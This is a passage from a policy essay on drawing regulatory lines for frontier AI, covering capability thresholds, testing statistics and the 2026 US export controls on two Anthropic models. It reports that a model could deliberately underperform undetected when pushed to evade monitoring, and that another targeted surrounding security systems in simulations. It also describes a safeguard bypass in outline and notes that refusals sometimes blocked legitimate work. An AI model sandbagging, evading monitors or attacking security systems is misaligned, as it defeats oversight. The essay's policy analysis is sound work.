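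Neither court had to decide whether anyone could tell when a use crossed the line Anthropic wanted to draw. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in the Washington case, the government claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installing it on government systems, then dropped the claim. If Anthropic can't reach its model on a closed network, it presumably can't read what people ask it there either, and would have to learn about a forbidden use from its customer or the press. The public learned from the press that US forces had reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes that report to Al Jazeera.

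A developer in that position can rely on the customer's promise or train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals work on a closed network, but the model faces the same problem as the inspector in the data centre. It has to guess a purpose from a request, so it will sometimes refuse legitimate work. The judges in Washington counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had later fixed the problems. On that reasoning, the only way to enforce the boundary without relying on the customer's promise was also a reason to exclude the supplier.

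*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon can accept some purpose limits, and its treatment of Anthropic is harder to explain by the limits alone. But the Pentagon's acceptance of a limit doesn't mean that OpenAI can check compliance, and OpenAI's published principles don't settle whether it can.

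### Changing what outsiders can see

How easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use can change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. A few years later, militaries were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could then tell them apart easily, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the main change was in the rockets and where each side kept them.

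Something similar could happen with AI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. If these models continue to diverge from commercial ones, the line will become clearer to anyone who can examine both. It may not become clearer to anyone else, because satellite images can't show the difference and an army can still convert a commercial model quickly if it needs to.

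Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour, which outsiders can observe through its effects, than to limit what others possess. They admit that states would then act only after the damage is done. Waiting that long may be tolerable for a stolen database, but it's a poor way to deal with a pathogen.

Other boundaries are not necessarily easier for outsiders to check than the civilian-military one. A rule based on what a model can do avoids guessing its purpose, but someone still has to test the model, and a ministry that keeps its prompts secret may also refuse to provide its models for testing. A rule based on training compute requires someone to find the chips.

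## Drawing the line at dangerous capabilities

A rule about dangerous capabilities covers a model because of what it can do, regardless of who uses it. If an evaluator tests the model and finds that it has crossed a threshold, the evaluator issues a formal finding, called a designation, that imposes duties. If a hospital and an army run copies of the same model, the designation applies to both.

AI companies already designate their own models by capability. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level of ability gets stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in more detail, and legislators could write most of them into law.

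### Naming the harm

The procedure starts with a harm pathway, meaning a chain of events through which a model could contribute to mass harm. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five conditions:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe;
- people couldn't already cause it with the tools available in about 2021;
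- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could undo it.

Three kinds of capability are on the list: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

Drafters decide how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 50 people or $1 billion. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would therefore meet California's threshold but might fall below OpenAI's, although the company says its other safeguards cover many smaller harms.

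Requiring a test for each dangerous capability makes the later steps workable, but it can lead drafters to leave out a harm because it's hard to measure. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A government could test for this capability in its own weapons laboratories, so a national law needn't leave nuclear weapons out.

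A list of dangerous capabilities also doesn't cover harm caused by a model's lack of ability. A brittle targeting model that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher might score badly on every test of dangerous skills and so fall below any capability threshold. Drafters who worry about such accidents need another rule.

### Setting the threshold

A useful threshold specifies what the model can do, who it helps, and what they could do without it. These are the levels in OpenAI's framework, somewhat shortened:

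| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
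| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

The fixed dates prevent the common mistake of comparing each model only with the one before it. With that method, ten small improvements in a row could each look harmless but add up to a large one.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This level is close to OpenAI's High level. According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1.

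Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could plausibly help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

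Governments have used looser definitions. The US *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The definition applied regardless of who used the model, and it covered models with safeguards as well as models that lacked the dangerous ability but could easily be modified to have it.

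It did, however, require at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted that others in the field use "foundation model" without that minimum. A minimum size weakens a definition of danger because it excludes smaller models with the same abilities.

A new order rescinded the earlier one on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 2026 Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models" but makes government oversight of them voluntary and does not require licensing.

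Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the Commission can designate others it considers equivalent, based on factors such as test results, autonomy and number of users. This definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, but it isn't tied to any particular harm, so the leading models would qualify even if they were all harmless. Companies have to connect the category to actual dangers, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does when it lists cyber offence among its systemic risks.

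A threshold is too vague if two competent testers could agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" make such disagreement likely, and most of these definitions rely on them.

### Testing the model

A tester who asks a commercial model to break into a computer will mostly learn how often it refuses. Useful tests need *elicitation*, a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software it has. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), the testers should also train it further, since attackers could do the same.

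Some refusals remain, and OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model appeared less capable than it was on one biology test because it declined to answer 30% of the time.

Testers also choose how long a model may work. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or chunks of text, per task so that it can compare them over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth every time. If a model's scores are still rising when it reaches the limit, testers have stopped too early to conclude that it can't do a task.

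GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that others had only recently disclosed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test as well, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

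### What ten runs can show

AISI has also built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can practise attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete all of them.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

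Suppose a model had failed all ten. If its true chance of success on each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that the failures leave reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs this is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. The bound falls slowly as the testers add runs:

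| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 92%. A real target might notice the early failures and block later attempts, but AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

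Testers have to decide whether to measure what a model can ever do or what it does reliably. OpenAI measures both. For competition-style hacking challenges, it checks whether any of 12 attempts works, and for flaws in web applications, it measures how often a single attempt works. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score about 72% on the first measure and 10% on the second.

Small samples also make it hard to compare two models. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% after 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% after 6 in 10. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. Better evidence that the newer version had improved comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs, while the older version had never finished it.

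These calculations account only for chance. They don't correct for a budget that was too small, which would make the model look weaker than it is, or for a network without defenders, which would make it look stronger.

### Adding a margin and deciding

Tests can miss what a model can do, so a developer can leave a safety margin and act before it has proof. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model stay under the existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. OpenAI went further on cybersecurity. After its models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, it began planning as though every new model could reach the "High" risk level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

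A margin should at least cover the progress a developer expects before its next round of tests. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. If the threshold were a task that takes an expert ten hours, a developer that tests new models twice a year should act when its models can complete tasks that take an expert about four hours.

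On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not "rule out the possibility". OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI regards passing them as necessary for the High level but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

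OpenAI's stated reason was the gap between its tests and real attacks, not the number of runs. The same policy also makes sense when there are few runs, because a handful of failures can't rule out an ability.

The decision also shows how little models on either side of a threshold can differ. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough to be classified as High. On the consistency test, the two models scored 87% and 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the scores differed by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also had results from its own cyber range, so this gap may not have decided the classification.

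OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the next level up. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI didn't wait to confirm that the model had reached that level before pausing any internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

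Confirmation came on 1 September. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a well-defended operating system. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, because the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. Generalising from one browser and one operating system to "many hardened real-world critical systems" still took some judgement.

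By late October a cheap model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had reached the same level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra costs half as much as its predecessor and that OpenAI released it to all its main groups of paying users. OpenAI gives copying invoices into accounting software as an example of what Terra can be used for.

If a margin is too thin, the developer may first learn of a capability from an attack, but if it's too wide, nearly every new model qualifies and regulators can no longer use the label to decide where to look. With Terra, "Critical" soon stopped applying only to the most expensive model. That doesn't prove OpenAI's margin is too wide, since the company found that Terra met the threshold.

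### Attaching duties

At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires protection against theft while the company develops a model, and strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. It calls for the company to stop further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

With Astra, OpenAI paused only some of its work. It paused the work that broke its new rules and, after the Hugging Face incident, some of its frontier training for two weeks. It restarted the largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the designation. OpenAI may have met its own standard by then, but outsiders can't check because the company both writes the standard and decides when it has met it.

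The duties must address both malicious users and models that act against instructions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses software that monitors for misuse and can stop an agent mid-task.

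*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague". Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it's unclear how much assurance is enough. This is a serious problem for a legal duty, because a regulator can't enforce a duty unless it can name a result that would violate it. A drafter could cap the rate at which independent testers get past the safeguards, and update the cap as attacks improve.

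Safeguards can still depend on who the user is. One that OpenAI accepts is "trust-based access", which means giving the model to people who won't use it to cause severe harm. For example, selected testers got more of Astra's cyber abilities than the public did. A law could similarly designate a model by its capabilities and then set different duties for an army and a hospital. If the army had a less restricted copy, it would still be a designated model, and somebody would still have to protect it from theft.

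### Reviewing the model and the threshold

A designation can go out of date when a developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or publishes its weights. OpenAI's framework treats any test as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, and requires a new assessment after significant changes of this kind. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that a law should also require a new assessment for each new checkpoint, because otherwise a developer could release a different model under the same name without having it reassessed.

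Reviewing the threshold itself is riskier, because a company may move it as its models get close. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, with models "approaching or reaching" that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late October Help Net Security was still using the 2025 version to explain Terra's designation.

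Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 raises the same concern. By April 2026 the company had also reworded its threshold for AI research, and it said then that the change didn't significantly affect the substance. These changes may well be improvements, since the early thresholds were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. One safeguard would be to judge any model already in testing by both the old and new wording and publish both results.

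### Objections to designation

Developers assess the safety of their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. All of them work for an organisation that loses money when a launch is late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, but these are also internal.

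Companies don't always grade their own models leniently. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which presumably cost it money. But outsiders see only the designations companies choose to make, so they can't tell how many others should have been made. AISI's tests show that a government body can examine frontier models if it has access to them. Under its framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it and when such evaluation is "available and feasible". A law could give a regulator the right to test any model that meets a simple trigger, and to overrule the developer.

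OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that the whole industry would share, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Each developer would show that it has enough safeguards before passing the next threshold. The plan would measure models partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that these figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A shared threshold based on them would still depend on developers' assessments of their own models.

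**Models may recognise tests** and hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also warns that the model's awareness of tests limits what its alignment results can show. The evasion appeared largely when OpenAI had told the model to evade, so it is weaker evidence of what Astra would do uninstructed.

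A model can sandbag by deliberately failing a test, but it can't fake breaking into a browser. Sandbagging therefore casts doubt only on findings that a model is safe, which need more support. OpenAI's framework suggests either testing in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

**New abilities appear after release** because users build better tools around a model and spend more computing time on it than the testers did. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again, add restrictions or withdraw it. It can't restrict or withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies. This is a good reason to require a wider safety margin before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

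**Open-weight models soon catch up.** Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities. If AISI's estimate held for Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough because a lag measured on general tests may not hold for the Critical threshold.

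On this view, designating a closed model gains only a few months. The value of that delay depends on what people can do with it. A software company can repair flaws in that time, and OpenAI was reporting Astra's two V8 discoveries to the people who maintain the code. There is no comparable repair for a population's vulnerability to a new pathogen. The objection also assumes that designation applies only to the leading model. A general rule would also cover the open-weight model before its developer published it, though the rule would be difficult to apply to developers outside its jurisdiction.

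OpenAI's framework partly allows for this problem. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Legislators should be wary of copying that clause, because one careless release could weaken every developer's duties.

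### A model built inside a defence ministry

A definition like OpenAI's Critical level applies even to a defence ministry's own model if that model can break into many well-defended systems by itself.

But somebody must have the power to test a government's model, and none of the schemes above clearly provides that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies bind only those two companies. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report, although its definition would have covered a government model, and the oversight in the 2026 order is voluntary. The EU's duties apply to providers who put a model on the market, and a ministry that only uses its model internally arguably doesn't do that. To cover such a model, a law would have to name state developers and assign the testing to people with security clearances who don't report to the programme that built it.

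A commercial model is easier to regulate because the developer can test and designate it before a defense ministry buys a copy, and the finding also applies to that copy. If the ministry then trains its copy further on classified material, the original test no longer shows what the copy can do, and the developer may never learn that it needs retesting.

The duties would need some changes too. A military cyber unit might be trying to build exactly the ability that the Critical threshold describes, so requiring the model to refuse the unit's own operators would make little sense. But thieves could still copy the model, and an agent could still attack a system nobody had told it to attack, so rules on security, isolation and monitoring would be as useful in the ministry as they are at OpenAI.

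## The US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models by name because officials feared what people could make them do. It hadn't yet set a threshold for dangerous models, so it used export law, which mainly controls who receives a technology. Most customers lost access to both models for nearly three weeks.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

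President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and also requires them to set the threshold at which the director of the National Security Agency will designate a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps select. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

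Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved it.

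At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The agencies still had 50 days to set their threshold. The order's voluntary scheme didn't authorise mandatory licensing, but Commerce required a licence under a different law. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the new order.

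### How the controls ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its main term, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the terms.

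Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again while Fable 5 was still under export control. That order would be strange under a rule based only on what a model can do, but it makes sense if the government cares who the users are. The government knew which organisations would get Mythos 5, whereas members of the public could use Fable 5. The exemption also didn't separate civilian from military users. Reddie describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies, and they qualified because Commerce had put them on its list.

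Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

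OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic kept a similar limit on one of its two models after the controls ended. When it updated both in September, it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### A capability problem under a law about users

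Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, set out his two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

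The second ground depends on who might receive the item. Officials worried that Fable 5 could help people find and exploit software flaws, but to use this regulation they had to make a finding about foreign military intelligence. The Mayer Brown lawyers think the finding had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. They also note that the regulation is about particular countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person worldwide, which they call unprecedented.

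This table applies the letter's terms to some imaginary customers.

| Customer | Needed a licence? | Lost access to Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military-intelligence unit with a false name | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian hospital | Yes | Yes |
| An ally's army | Yes | Yes |
| American hospital | Only for foreign staff | Yes |
| US Army unit | Only for foreign staff | Yes |
| American criminal | No | Yes |

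Under the letter's terms, the American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, even if he knew how to get around the safeguards. He would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate him from the Canadians. The two hospitals and two armies would also have lost access, whatever they were using the model for. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the sudden loss of access.

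It isn't clear that using a model over the internet is an export. When a customer abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes back. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the weights, architecture or source code hasn't received the technology. The Commerce Department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export.

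Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible and distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling. The models' weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect some Anthropic employees and not the company's ordinary customers. The models' answers might also count as technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as hacking software. Controlling all access to a running model is the third possibility and the hardest to justify.

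The Harvard essay objects to the theory about answers because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. It also considers an argument Commerce could make, that access gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation seems no better a reason to treat access as a release than the possibility of reverse engineering.

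On balance, the theory looks weak for ordinary customers. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

Legion LegalTech, a startup that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once it had the model back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on the government's authority.

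### What the bypass showed

Anthropic confirms that the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and computing suppliers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. According to the administration's account in Fox Business, five other companies testing the model also found a workaround. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

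The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a narrow technique that mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is more worrying than the first statement suggested, although defenders write such demonstrations too.

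Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" work. Officials quoted by Fox Business believed the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. A security researcher who had reviewed the findings sided with Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports her view that the Amazon team had been asking what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

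Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence gained nothing from Fable 5 on these tasks that it couldn't get from a Chinese model.

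Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to produce. It doesn't show that the bypass couldn't have produced more. Testers would have to try the bypass on difficult attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out and weaker models can't. Anthropic concludes that the bypass gave no access to those abilities, but its post doesn't include results from such a test. The officials who claimed that the bypass did give access to them offered no public evidence either.

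Accounts of the hours before the letter also differ. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details and demanded that the company take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit the military-intelligence ground much better than a bypass of Fable 5 does. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

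Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, since the two were already in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. Hegseth's public delight at the controls added to the suspicion. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials had a wider concern about cyber abilities, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was threatened with prosecution.

### What a better procedure would need

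Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability test, the government restricts any model with the dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The capability test is easier to administer, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

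The public evidence does not support restricting only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under either test. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass added little, so Fable 5 passes the first test. Under the second, Commerce should also have restricted GPT-5.5 and the other models that could do the same tasks. The controls make sense only if the bypass opened up much more than Amazon's examples showed, and the public accounts do not establish whether it did. A drafter can avoid this confusion by stating in advance which test applies and requiring the regulator to try the same bypass, or the same tasks, on models that people can already use.

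The criteria should be public even if the test questions are secret. The June order classifies the whole benchmarking process and has agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy keeps test questions out of training data and useful attack methods away from criminals, but neither reason applies to a plain description of what a model has to do to meet the criteria.

A separate standard for bypasses would help too, because a flaw in the safeguards isn't the same as a new ability in the model. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher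 on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little effort. A regulator could use these criteria, but it shouldn't leave the scoring to the company whose safeguards failed.

Hoefer's best argument for acting early is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread. That is a reason to allow emergency orders, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. But a hosted model is unusually easy to switch off and on, so the first order can be short. A law could let the regulator restrict a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless the regulator gave the developer its evidence and stated the conditions for lifting the restriction.

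Anthropic had no such route in June. It could apply for export licences, which is impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users, or negotiate until Lutnick wrote another letter. On 18 June four members of Congress sent him twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what he would require before lifting the controls, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before they were imposed. Another developer would need the same answers, and the settlement doesn't provide them. Blocking one technique 99% of the time may have satisfied Commerce, or the promises of future access may have mattered more.

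The trusted-partner exemption also needs published criteria. The exemption is a sensible intermediate step because it lets defenders use a powerful model while the developer repairs the public version. But a hospital or an allied defence ministry that wasn't on the list had no stated way to join it, and a government that chooses the partners privately can favour its friends.

Finally, a regulator should be able to restrict what a hosted model is used for instead of restricting access by nationality. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. If the law had allowed it, Commerce could have told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a fix. The hospitals could have kept using Fable 5 for everything else. If the bypass also got past the classifier that identifies cybersecurity requests, this wouldn't be enough, and a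 full shutdown might be the only safe order.

The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest instead that Commerce publish technical criteria under a temporary export category that applies to every developer. That would be fairer than a letter to one company. But even if the Remote Access Security Act backed it, the rule would still restrict customers by where they come from, so it would not restrict American criminals. Export controls suit the models' weights better, because a foreign army that obtained a copy could run it on its own machines, where Anthropic couldn't switch it off.

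## Drawing the line at scale

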